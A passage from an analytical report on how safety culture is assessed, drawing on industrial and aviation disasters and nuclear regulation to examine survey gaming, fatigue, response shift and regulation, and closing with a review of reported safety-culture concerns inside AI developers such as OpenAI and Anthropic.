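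Injury rates also gave false reassurance before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety* reports that Transocean said the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time incident (an injury that keeps someone off work). In the Insurance Journal (2012), the Chemical Safety Board's chairman criticized companies that concentrated on injury rates while "virtually overlooking" the barriers that prevent major accidents. The board included BP and Transocean in that criticism and, according to OHS Insider's *CSB's report Deepwater Horizon incident addresses safety culture issues*, also found that their bonus schemes gave little weight to process safety. BP had faced the same criticism after Texas City, so its managers had good reason to know that a low injury rate did not rule out a disaster.

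### Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. Flight-control software called MCAS played a major part in both crashes. The FAA had certified the aircraft partly through "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. They have a conflict of interest, because the company that pays them wants its designs approved.

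Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification. Of the more than 520 who took part, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. Four-fifths of those, or about 31% of all respondents, had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role.

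Other answers were more reassuring. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. More than 80% were confident that they could address concerns about such pressure, according to Business Insider. The committee criticized Muilenburg for emphasizing the 97% and not answering the question about the 39%. The criticism is fair, because employees can know how to report pressure and still be under it.

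Boeing did respond in some ways. The presentation of the results was titled "Undue Pressure: Key Learnings and Next Steps". Boeing's chief engineer testified that the company trained managers in how to treat these employees and audited its own follow-up, and that the FAA had reviewed and agreed with that work. The Wall Street Journal reported that a board member said an internal review had found no sign that pressure had compromised safety. Congress learned about the survey from a whistleblower. Boeing had not included it in the documents it formally handed over, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*.

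Boeing had nearly two years between the survey and the first crash, far longer than BP or Transocean had. But the survey is less closely connected to the accidents, because it covered several airliner programmes, not just the MAX, and nothing in the published results concerns MCAS. Boeing's test records contained a more specific warning. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

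The committee's account is also partly a political document, because its majority staff wrote it (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The survey figures come from Boeing's own presentation, so they are more reliable than the committee's view that they showed a "disturbing picture" of the company's culture.

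### Boeing after the crashes

After the crashes, Boeing created a board committee on safety, an online portal for reporting concerns and a company-wide safety management system, which the FAA accepted for the airliner division in 2020. Congress required an independent assessment, which an expert panel conducted from March 2023 to February 2024. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* presents the results.

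The panel examined more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys carried out by Boeing and two of its unions, and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company. Many employees did not know the purpose or procedures of Boeing's safety culture programme. Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with the authorized representatives, but managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and furloughs.

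Some of Boeing's own measures were poor indicators of whether its reforms were working. The company counted how many employees had completed safety management training, but did not measure what they had learned. The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual executive bonus award for 2022.

This was a thorough assessment, but it would be hard to use as a baseline. The panel classified survey responses as positive or negative and relied mostly on qualitative analysis, so it produced no score to compare with the 39% from 2016. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the published report. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more cautious.

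The panel made 53 recommendations, including that Boeing regularly survey its safety culture, promptly report the results to leaders and track each correction until it was complete. The FAA agreed with all of them in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### Assessments that led to correction

The best-documented case of an assessment with consequences also comes from Davis-Besse, although it took place after the corrosion was discovered. The owner promised an independent evaluation of the plant's safety culture as part of its plan to restart the reactor. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) describes how four consultants surveyed staff, conducted 88 interviews and watched people at work in February 2003. The interviewees also rated the organization on scales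 with written descriptions of good and bad behaviour.

The consultants looked for five characteristics, such as clear accountability for safety and a habit of learning from experience. They concluded that these were "not yet clearly evident", despite new funding and a serious effort to encourage reporting. Attitudes were generally positive but differed widely between work groups and between managers and their staff. The plant also had no systematic way of learning from its past.

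The NRC allowed the reactor to restart 13 months later, in March 2004, on condition that outsiders assess the plant's safety culture every year for at least five years. The owner could not sell power from the reactor until the NRC was satisfied, so it had a strong financial reason to correct its weaknesses. BP's executives, however, were free to keep the refinery running after they received the Telos findings. This difference probably mattered more than any difference between the two assessments.

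Millstone recovered under similar regulatory pressure. Its staff had often moved used fuel out of a reactor before the fuel had cooled for the required 150 hours, and the NRC had knowingly tolerated this. After the shutdown in 1996, the NRC fined the owner $2.1 million and ordered it to hire an independent firm to oversee its employee concerns programme. One of the three reactors restarted after more than two years and another after more than three, but the third never restarted.

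Lochbaum, whose report is otherwise very critical of the NRC, judges that the agency's interventions at both plants were successful and lasting, arguing that later safety problems came from poor maintenance, deficient procedures and faulty equipment rather than from a poor safety culture. That distinction is doubtful, because poor maintenance was one of the main signs of a bad safety culture at Texas City. Both owners also spent more than $100 million on repairs, so it is impossible to say how much the culture assessments contributed.

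The Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey are a better example of correction before a disaster. The NRC carried out a special review in late 2003 because it was worried that the owner was running reactors with broken safety equipment. The owner brought in three outside teams. One team's survey found that 15% to 20% of workers did not think the employee concerns programme was a workable way to report problems. All three teams concluded that the main weakness was slow and ineffective repairs.

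By July 2004, the owner was reviewing disciplinary decisions for signs of retaliation, monitoring overdue repairs and counting maintenance jobs that had to be redone. These measures addressed the teams' findings, and the owner could check its progress without another survey.

The first correction of safety culture problems at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania did not last. A survey in late 2006 had traced the problems to two departments, maintenance and radiation protection. Workers made fewer allegations to the NRC in 2007, which made the correction look successful, but the number rose significantly in 2008. In January 2009, the NRC warned the owner that staff might be afraid to speak up.

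### What accident cases cannot show

People study Texas City and Deepwater Horizon because major accidents happened there. Such cases can show that a warning existed, but not how often similar warnings occur without an accident. Suppose that five of 1,000 industrial sites have a major accident within two years of a survey, and that staff at all five had complained of severe production pressure. If staff at 50 of the other 995 sites made the same complaint, about 9% of the sites with complaints had an accident. If staff at 500 of the others made it, the figure is about 1%. Investigators who studied only the five accidents would find the same evidence in either case.

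BP's executives had a similar problem. The Chemical Safety Board found that internal documents from 2002 to 2005 revealed significant safety problems at Texas City and 34 other BP business units, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSB Investigation of BP Texas City Refinery Disaster Continues*. An executive who took every warning seriously would have had 35 units to investigate. The existence of a warning did not distinguish Texas City from the other 34, although other facts did, such as its deaths and its repair record.

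Survey percentages from different organizations offer no obvious threshold for danger either. The nuclear figures below come from Lochbaum.

| Organization | Year | Worrying answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and Hope Creek | 2003 | Could not use the employee concerns programme without fear of retaliation | 6% |
| Davis-Besse | 2003 | Could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation | 7% |
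| Millstone | 1997 | Knew co-workers who would not use the employee concerns programme | 11% |
| The NRC's own staff | 2015 | Could not disclose a suspected violation without fear of reprisal | 13% |
| San Onofre nuclear plant | 2010 | Expected retaliation against people who took concerns to the NRC | Nearly 25% |
| Boeing's authorized representatives | 2016 | Had experienced undue pressure | 39% |
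| Deepwater Horizon | 2010 | Did not feel able to report a risky mistake of their own without reprisal | 53.7% |

The questions differ too much to rank the results, and the nuclear plants' figures date from after the NRC had become concerned about the plants. But a manager could not have relied on a simple rule such as "investigate if more than 10% are afraid", which would have flagged the NRC itself and passed Davis-Besse while the plant was still shut down because of its failures.

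Successful intervention makes the false-alarm rate even harder to estimate. Salem and Hope Creek had no major accident after their surveys, but we can't tell from the record whether the repairs prevented one or none would have happened without them. Counting every warning without an accident as a false alarm would make a useful instrument look worse than it was.

Hindsight also affects which answers people notice. After the blowout, journalists emphasized the fear reported in the Deepwater Horizon survey, but a manager who read the same survey beforehand could have been reassured that almost everyone felt able to raise concerns. Even the specialist consultants at Davis-Besse had read several reports on the causes of the corrosion before their visit, so they already knew which weaknesses to expect.

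A warning that comes before an accident may also be unrelated to its cause. In 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, told Boeing's leaders that exhausted staff and schedule pressure were endangering safety. He wrote to the whole board less than three weeks before the second crash. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems described in his letter had contributed to either crash, though he may still have been right about conditions at the factory.

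Researchers could reduce hindsight bias by mixing surveys from sites that later had accidents with surveys from similar sites that did not. Assessors would then try to pick out the sites in greatest danger, without seeing names or dates. The researchers would also need to record where managers had acted on the results, to avoid mistaking a prevented accident for a false alarm.

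## How can the measurements mislead?

A safety culture survey can mislead even managers who read the results promptly and want to act on them. Staff may have reasons to give false answers, or may have stopped reading the questions carefully. They may also answer honestly but by a standard that has slipped since the last survey, so scores can stay level while practice gets worse. This last weakness matters most for detecting drift.

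### Gaming

People game a measure when they improve the number without improving what it is supposed to represent. A manager whose bonus depends on a low injury rate can make the workplace safer or, at lower cost, discourage injured workers from reporting. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from industrial disasters to AI. They list "easily-gamed standards" among the hazards and warn that people come to perform risk-management tasks for their own sake, whether or not the tasks reduce risk.

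Suppressed reporting is the best-documented way these measurements mislead. According to Lochbaum, by July 1997 the NRC had received 27 allegations that year from workers at the Zion plant in Illinois, and 15 of them claimed that managers had harassed or discriminated against people for raising safety concerns. If the claims were true, Zion's internal log would have looked better as managers frightened more workers, because fewer concerns would have been recorded. The NRC heard about the problem only because workers could complain to someone outside the company.

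It is hard to find documented cases of managers coaching staff before a safety culture questionnaire or earning a bonus for a high score. The closest case is Boeing, where lawyers briefed some of the people the expert panel interviewed. Coaching may be rare, or it may just be rarely documented.

One remedy is to ensure that nobody gains from a high score, but this has drawbacks. The US Navy shows a squadron's survey results only to its commanding officer, and other commanders see only pooled figures. This removes most of the reason for coaching, but senior officers can't intervene in a squadron whose results they never see. Taking safety measures out of bonuses can also backfire. At Texas City, the share of process safety tasks completed on time fell after the refinery stopped using it to calculate bonuses.

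### Survey fatigue

The Navy's survey also provides the best evidence of what happens when people tire of answering. *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys* (O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues, 2011) examined 110,014 questionnaires that Navy and Marine Corps aircrew completed from 2000 to 2009. The researchers had planned to test whether the survey's questions grouped together as intended, but they found so many signs of careless answering that they wrote about those instead.

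In 8% of the questionnaires, the respondent gave the same rating to all 52 of the statements that the researchers compared. In another 25%, the respondent used only two of the five possible ratings. One statement appeared twice with identical wording, but the correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.69. Of the people who finished within ten minutes, 49% gave the same rating to at least 45 statements, compared with 28% of those who took longer.

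Answers to the survey became more uniform over time. In 2000 the average respondent gave their most frequent rating to about 36 statements, and by 2009 to more than 40. Uniform answers can be sincere, since a contented pilot might agree with everything. In October 2004, however, the Navy began requiring every squadron to complete the survey twice a year, and O'Connor and colleagues suspect that people who could not refuse clicked through it as fast as possible. Compulsion is probably only part of the explanation, because the trend ran through the whole decade.

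Making a boring survey compulsory raises the response rate but worsens the answers, and bad answers are much harder to notice than a low response rate. Suppose 30% of a squadron ticks "agree" for every question. If the average score among the other 70% falls by half a point, the squadron's average falls by only 0.35 points.

O'Connor and colleagues recommend shortening surveys, simplifying the questions, and telling people what changed because of their answers. According to Shaw, Britain's nuclear researchers dealt with confusing questions by asking workers to think aloud as they read drafts. Many surveys also include a few negative statements, so that anyone who agrees with everything contradicts themselves. In the Navy's survey, these statements seem to have confused careful readers too. The negative statements drew unfavourable answers 16% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the whole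 survey.

### Fear of being identified

An anonymous survey may still ask for a respondent's department, rank and years of service, and sometimes only one person fits those answers. Anyone who notices this has a reason to answer cautiously. Such caution can be reasonable. *NRC and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2014) quotes the report of a focus group at the NRC's Texas office, set up after a 2009 survey of the agency's own staff. Employees said they had taken problems with their supervisor to a more senior manager under an "open door" policy, and that the supervisor soon found out and confronted them.

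Surveys can include direct questions about fear, but the answers probably understate it. In 2012, 39% of NRC staff did not believe they could tell their supervisor the truth without fear of reprisal. The most frightened employees had the most reason to skip the survey or give a reassuring answer.

An outside body can collect the answers, ask for few personal details and report results only for large groups, but these precautions remove information. If the smallest group in the report is ten people, a frightened team of eight appears only as part of its department's average. Anonymity also makes serious claims hard to check. Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a 1996 survey of engineers at an American nuclear plant in which two respondents made claims about particular individuals. The survey team left these claims out of its report because it could not go back and ask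 for evidence.

### Self-flattering answers

In Carroll's survey, 99% of respondents agreed that safety and quality were as much their responsibility as anyone's, but 85% also agreed that too many people at the plant were worried about being blamed for mistakes. Personal responsibility scores were also nearly perfect in the American nuclear study. People tend to describe themselves favourably, and they are more critical when asked about the plant.

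Managers' answers have the same bias, because on many questions they are grading their own work. In Carroll's survey, 91% of managers and supervisors agreed that the plant found and fixed problems and workarounds promptly, but only 48% of the other engineers did. A survey of mostly managers would have made the plant look excellent.

This bias may also explain some of the high scores in Britain's nuclear survey. The average for "challenge", which covers whether people question what they see, was 4.4 out of 5, which Shaw interprets as very high. But respondents were partly describing themselves and their close colleagues. Accountability, which depends more on how the organization treats them, scored 3.44.

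Comparing managers' answers with those of staff helps, as does asking people what others do, but neither method shows who is right. Staff with a grievance may judge their managers too harshly, so a gap like the one between 91% and 48% is best used as a reason to check the repair records. The wording of the questions also matters. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Assessment Guidance*, written for pipeline companies, warns that survey questions are often leading and tend to be framed positively.

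### Staff who leave before the next survey

Dissatisfied employees are more likely to resign, which removes their low scores from later surveys. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 employees rate its safety at 4 and the other 20 rate it at 2, for an average of 3.6. If ten of the critics leave and ten recruits who rate it at 4 replace them, the average rises to 3.8, although nothing has improved. If everyone then lowered their rating by 0.2, the average would return to 3.6 and the company would appear stable.

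No published study seems to have measured how the departure of dissatisfied staff changes an organization's safety scores. The nearest evidence shows only how much the mix of respondents can change. In *Longitudinal evaluation of a programme for safety culture change*, a study of Australian mental health nurses, 14 of the 137 respondents to the first survey were managers. A year later, none of the 104 respondents gave their role as manager, though ten chose "other". If managers and staff there had disagreed as much as they did at Carroll's plant, the absence of managers alone would have lowered agreement from about 52% to 48%.

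A company could reduce this problem by giving each employee a confidential code and comparing only people who answered both surveys. Staff would have to trust whoever holds the codes, and the comparison would still leave out everyone who had resigned. Exit surveys could reach some of them, but people who need a reference have a reason to hold back criticism. The Navy's survey was fully anonymous, so O'Connor and colleagues could not link anyone's answers over time, even though aviators usually stay in a squadron for only two or three years.

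### Response shift

Response shift is a change in the standard people use when they answer, so that equal scores at two dates mean different things. It can happen even if the same people answer honestly and carefully every time.

Suppose staff at a plant rate how quickly managers get faults repaired, on a five-point scale. They give a 4 if repairs take the time they consider acceptable, and one point less for every ten days beyond that. At the first survey, staff consider 10 days acceptable and repairs take 10 days, so the score is 4. Three years later, repairs take 30 days, but staff have come to accept 25, so the score is 3.5, when by the original standard it would be 2.

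The survey has registered only a quarter of the decline, and a manager could easily dismiss half a point as noise. In general, if the staff's standard shifts by some fraction of the change in practice, the survey misses that fraction. If staff had come to accept 30 days, the score would still be 4. Vaughan's account of Challenger would lead us to expect such a shift, because each safe flight with damaged seals changed what the engineers considered acceptable.

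Most discussion of response shift concerns training that raises people's standards and makes them rate themselves more harshly. *Patient safety culture in a university hospital emergency department in Switzerland* compares staff's answers to the same questionnaire before and after a training course. Positive answers about management support rose by 11.8%, while positive answers about supervisors fell by 15%. Supervisors may have got worse, or the course may have taught staff to expect more of them. None of the changes was statistically significant, so chance could also explain them.

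One remedy is the retrospective pretest, in which people rate the present and the past in one sitting and therefore by the same standard. *Advancing Health Equity Through Equity-Centered Leadership Development with Interprofessional Healthcare Teams* used it to assess a leadership course, asking participants to rate their current skills and their skills six months earlier. At the plant with slow repairs, staff who now accept 25 days would give the old 10-day repairs the top score of 5 and today's repairs 3.5, a fall of 1.5 points, compared with half a point in the ordinary surveys.

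The method depends on memory. People can think back to the date of a training course, but a gradual decline has no such date, and recent recruits never saw the old practice. People may also remember the past as worse than it was because they want to report progress. The extra questions also lead to fewer complete responses. In *Evaluation of a guided continuous quality improvement program in community pharmacies*, 112 of 157 staff responded to a retrospective safety culture questionnaire, but only 69 completed both the "before" and "after" parts. Few studies have tested whether response shift affects safety climate scores, and their results are mixed, so nobody knows how large the effect usually is.

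### Questions that hold the standard still

Answers to questions about specific recent events depend less on the respondent's standards. "How many days did your last repair request take?" has the same answer whether the employee considers 30 days normal or scandalous. However, the survey's designers must know in advance which facts to ask about, and respondents may misremember them.

Carroll's team asked a more open question, inviting engineers to describe something recent that showed how strong or weak the plant's safety culture was, and 66 of the 115 respondents did. One described a plan for outside contractors to clean a tank without rescuers standing by. When someone objected, a supervisor replied that the written procedure did not class the tank as a confined space and that plant rules did not cover contractors. An outsider can judge that story by their own standards, which isn't possible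 with a rating of 3. But people tell stories about events that struck them as unusual, and a risk everyone has accepted may not come to mind.

Fixed written scenarios can measure the standard itself. At each survey, the plant could ask staff to rate the same imaginary case, in which a leaking valve waits 20 days for repair. Suppose staff rate the case 3 in the first survey and 4.5 three years later. The case has not changed, so the extra 1.5 points must come from a lower standard. Adding them to the half-point fall in the plant's own score gives the full decline of two points. Real answers would be much less tidy. The method also assumes that people judge an imaginary plant as they judge their own, and it works only if someone has written a scenario about the practice that is drifting.

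A simpler use of fixed wording is to have staff choose the description that best matches their workplace. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports a test of this in a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in 2013. For each of 28 topics, staff chose one of five descriptions of behaviour, shuffled so the best answer was not obvious. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing.

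Staff had mostly described a mature safety culture, but the accident investigators found that the crew had departed from the standard radio calls and turned without the loadmaster's clearance. The co-pilot had seen the post but said nothing. The crew had also paid less attention to the rotor's distance from obstacles because taxiing there the week before had been uneventful, and the precedents Vaughan describes begin in the same way.

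Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concluded that such assessments predict safety "inversely", but a single accident can't support such a strong claim. Only 31 of the 76 staff had responded, and the researchers themselves decided which of the investigators' findings matched which descriptions. Also, 32% of respondents chose a description in which crews broke rules for operational advantage, so the survey did contain a warning. The case does show that respondents can give flattering answers even when they choose from fixed descriptions.

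The researchers were following up a similar comparison from the oil industry. Antonsen's *Assessing Safety Culture* compared a 2003 survey of the Norwegian platform Snorre Alpha with investigations of a gas blowout there in 2004, and found that they contradicted each other. The platform's operator, Statoil (2005), concluded that its organization had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions. But Statoil had taken over the field only in January 2003 and then reorganized it, so conditions may have worsened after the survey.

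Outside raters have less reason to flatter an organization, and they haven't gradually got used to its practices as its staff may have. According to the Canadian guidance, they may also misread what they see because they know little about the organization's history and hazards, so it suggests mixed teams of staff and outsiders. Outside raters who return every year can get used to a decline too, and the NRC knew about Millstone's early fuel transfers for years without stopping them. New raters could check for this by scoring old and recent records with the dates removed.

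Safety ratings also depend on what the raters look at. According to Lofquist, Norway's transport ministry heard from several sources in the mid-2000s that safety margins in civil aviation were shrinking. The ministry asked the country's accident investigators for a review, which concluded, with qualifications, that safety was still "high". The warnings and the review could both be right, because margins can shrink for some time before the accident record gets worse.

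### Can culture be measured at all?

Some critics argue that better questions will not help, because culture consists of shared meanings and habits that a score cannot represent. They also argue that two methods can describe different cultures in the same organization. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, compared questionnaires with interviews at Norway's rail administration, found that the results differed, and concluded that questionnaires alone are insufficient. The organization worked hard to correct the weaknesses the assessment identified, but its corrections had the same kinds of weakness.

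Another criticism is that "safety culture" becomes a circular explanation after an accident. Norway has required oil companies since 2001 to promote a sound "health, safety and environment culture". Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, found that the regulator's accident investigators described organizations that had broken many rules as having a poor culture, then used that culture to explain the violations. This explains nothing, and investigators who stop at "poor culture" may never ask whether the rule was workable or the crew was understaffed.

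The circularity objection applies to explanations made after the fact. A survey completed before an accident is not circular, because it can turn out to be wrong, as the Dutch one partly did. The American nuclear study found a weak relationship between survey scores and later shutdowns, which would be hard to explain if the scores measured nothing.

Critics also say that talk of culture diverts attention from power and resources. The Norwegian regulator had wanted companies to examine management and working conditions, but one of its officials told Bye and colleagues that companies had "focused on the individual and individual responsibility". Carroll's survey shows how a reassuring overall verdict can also divert attention from such problems. Engineers complained about overwork, forced overtime and supervisors who lacked the resources to do their jobs. The team's report included these complaints,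 but its first conclusion was that the safety culture was "essentially healthy". Carroll knew of no specific action that the departments took afterwards.

Most defenders of surveys agree that a score means little by itself. The Canada Energy Regulator advises companies to use at least three methods and compare the results, and O'Connor and colleagues also recommend combining surveys with interviews and observation. Combining methods works best if their errors differ. Interviews can correct for careless survey answers, but employees who have normalized a risk will sincerely give the same answer in a survey and an interview. Records and outsiders are more useful for detecting that problem than asking employees again in a different format.

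### A survey as the start of an inquiry

Carroll, a management researcher at MIT, makes a different defence. In 1996 the vice president in charge of the nuclear plant noticed that some engineers were unwilling to speak in meetings, and asked a team that included Carroll to investigate. The team sent a questionnaire to all 130 people in the engineering department and received 115 replies. It had no earlier survey for comparison and knew of no accepted criteria for a healthy safety culture, so it used the results as a source of questions to put to the staff.

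For example, the team did not know how to interpret the finding that 85% thought too many people were worried about blame. It invited everyone to group interviews, held separately for managers, supervisors and other staff, and took notes only on a flip chart that the whole group could see. Engineers explained that after recent job cuts they feared a single recorded mistake could put them on the next list of layoffs. The team also learned that staff recognized direct threats to safety but did not always see schedule pressure as a threat. A rating scale would probably have missed that, and drift can develop when staff overlook such threats.

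Carroll argues that every survey is also an intervention, because staff watch how managers respond and judge from that whether speaking up is worthwhile. *How Safety Culture Surveys Influence the Quality and Safety of Healthcare Organisations* later took up this idea, using interviews with 61 clinicians in England to study how a survey followed by a staff debriefing might change the way a department works.

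The results at Carroll's plant were modest. Three senior managers received private feedback, and at least two of them tried to be less aggressive or controlling. But the plant never repeated the survey, so nobody can tell whether the culture improved. Even a second survey could have been hard to interpret. If the first one changed how people thought and talked about safety, their answers may have differed for that reason alone. An organization that wants to track change and also encourage people to think and talk about safety could ask a short set of identical questions every year and use interviews to explore unexpected answers.

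### Should a regulator require a good safety culture?

Measurement difficulties also affect what a regulator can demand. The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) sets out an "expectation" that everyone the agency regulates will maintain a positive safety culture. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, mocks the NRC for declaring such a culture vital to public safety and then not requiring it. Under this policy, a plant with none of the nine traits of a positive safety culture is as acceptable to the NRC as one with all nine.

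When the commissioners approved the statement, they were concerned about "the lack of specificity" in how to put it into practice, and wanted companies to use it "as they deem appropriate". Because the policy was not a regulation, they told NRC staff to get further approval before doing anything beyond communication and education. The policy also has to suit very different organizations, and the NRC expects each one's safety culture to be proportionate to the risks of its work. This caution is reasonable because an inspector can't fairly penalize a company for lacking a "questioning attitude" that nobody has defined precisely.

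Norway's experience partly supports the NRC. Its regulator did make a sound culture a legal requirement, but didn't define what that meant. When investigators cited poor culture after accidents, the press focused on that criticism and one company's share price fell. Oil companies and unions accused the regulator of exaggerating, and the argument drew attention away from the investigators' other findings. The regulator then used the term very sparingly. Bye and colleagues also cite a more favourable view, that a vague requirement can push companies to explore problems they would otherwise ignore.

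The NRC can act on specific misconduct, so its approach is less voluntary than Lochbaum's criticism suggests. In 1998 it found that a supervisor at the South Texas Project plant had retaliated against four workers, and it ordered the owner to assess the plant's safety culture periodically and to consider employees' views when appraising supervisors. Lochbaum credits such interventions with restoring a good safety culture at several plants. But they usually came after workers had complained or serious faults had emerged, so relying on them would mean detecting drift late.

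The South Texas order also suggests a compromise for regulators, who can't easily enforce a good culture. They can require a company to run the same survey at fixed intervals, show the results to outsiders and record what it did about them. An inspector could check this without defining a good safety culture.

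## What is known about safety culture inside AI developers?

Outsiders know much less about safety culture at AI developers than at Davis-Besse or Texas City, where consultants surveyed the staff and the findings later became public. The evidence on AI developers consists mainly of resignation essays, interviews with journalists, ratings of published policies and a few surveys, most of which focused on other subjects.

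### A resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models. He was therefore well placed to see how much care went into a launch.

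Robinson mainly argues that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as AI becomes more capable. He wants AI developers to learn from nuclear power and aviation, which use layers of backup and careful planning to keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

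Readers can judge this argument without trusting Robinson, because OpenAI publicly calls its approach "iterative deployment" and some of its failures are public. His claim that the company's "culture is broken" is harder to check. It is one person's opinion, and a colleague who was content with OpenAI's safety work would have had little reason to write an essay about it.

Robinson describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but says the company "sprints from one launch to the next". His description resembles Rasmussen's account of drift, in which ordinary pressures push capable people towards the limit of safe operation. If Robinson is right, questions about personal attitudes would not reveal the problem, because his colleagues would probably agree that safety is their responsibility, as nearly everyone did in the American nuclear study.

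OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures may be valuable, but they don't address Robinson's complaint about the pace of launches.

A decision from the same week is better evidence in OpenAI's favour. According to Constantin, the company shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Only conflicts like this one, between safety and another goal, can show whether safety is a company's overriding priority.

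### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

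This resembles Texas City more than Challenger, because the staff recognize the danger. A survey could probably detect fears like those Mills describes, and could compare executives' answers with their staff's. However, a fear that executives will choose profit is a prediction, and an account of a particular launch where they did so would be stronger evidence.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first main stage of building it, to improve security. The spokesperson also pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, so not releasing a model is only limited evidence of caution.

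A past delay is more convincing than a promise to delay, but companies can choose which delays to mention. For example, a developer might face 20 conflicts between safety and schedule each year, and put safety first in 15 of them in the first year but only five in the second. If it announced two delays each year, outsiders would see no change. They would need the complete list of conflicts to notice the decline.

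### Disputes at Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture while growing to more than 5,000 employees and selling shares to the public. This claim comes from three former employees and two people familiar with the company.

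Their account is plausible because rapid growth can change a culture even if nobody changes their mind. People who joined Anthropic because they feared advanced AI may now be a minority among colleagues who joined for other reasons. This would be a real change in the organization, unlike the misleading rise in scores when critics resign. A survey that recorded when people joined could detect it.

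Some of the harshest criticism is about something other than safety culture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that it was reckless to continue developing advanced AI at all. Someone could hold either view about a company whose staff report every mistake and follow every procedure. The nuclear instruments were not designed to settle such a dispute, because they measure how carefully people run a reactor, on the assumption that it should be running.

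Anthropic's spokesperson said the company wants AI developers to compete on safety and remains true to its original vision. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In Schein's terms, both statements are espoused values. Anthropic also had a safety team before it had a product, which is a more tangible sign of safety culture. Anyone with access to the company's records could check how that team's share of staff and computing power has changed as the company has grown.

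### Counting the critics

The number of people who talk to a journalist is weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree. If 2% of the staff at a company of 5,000 were deeply worried about safety, that would be 100 people, and at 20% it would be 1,000. A persistent reporter could find five sources, or two dozen, in either case.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). It is hard to say what share of the relevant staff this represents. Google and Meta employ many people who have nothing to do with advanced AI, and some employees who agreed with the letter may never have seen it or may have preferred not to sign.

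The signatories' opinion of their own employers is also unclear. An employee who thinks their company is careful might sign because competition is forcing every company to hurry. Still, more than a thousand employees who signed the letter were willing to support a possible slowdown. This is a mildly encouraging sign that they are free to speak, although criticizing an industry's pace is probably easier than reporting one's own manager.

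Similar complaints go back several years. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report on safety worries among staff at leading companies. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covered the resignation two months later of Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (making AI do what people intend), who accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. *One exit after another* (Tech Brew, 2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February 2026, for various reasons. That September, researchers interviewed for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) said the leading companies were racing to build more capable AI while safety fell behind.

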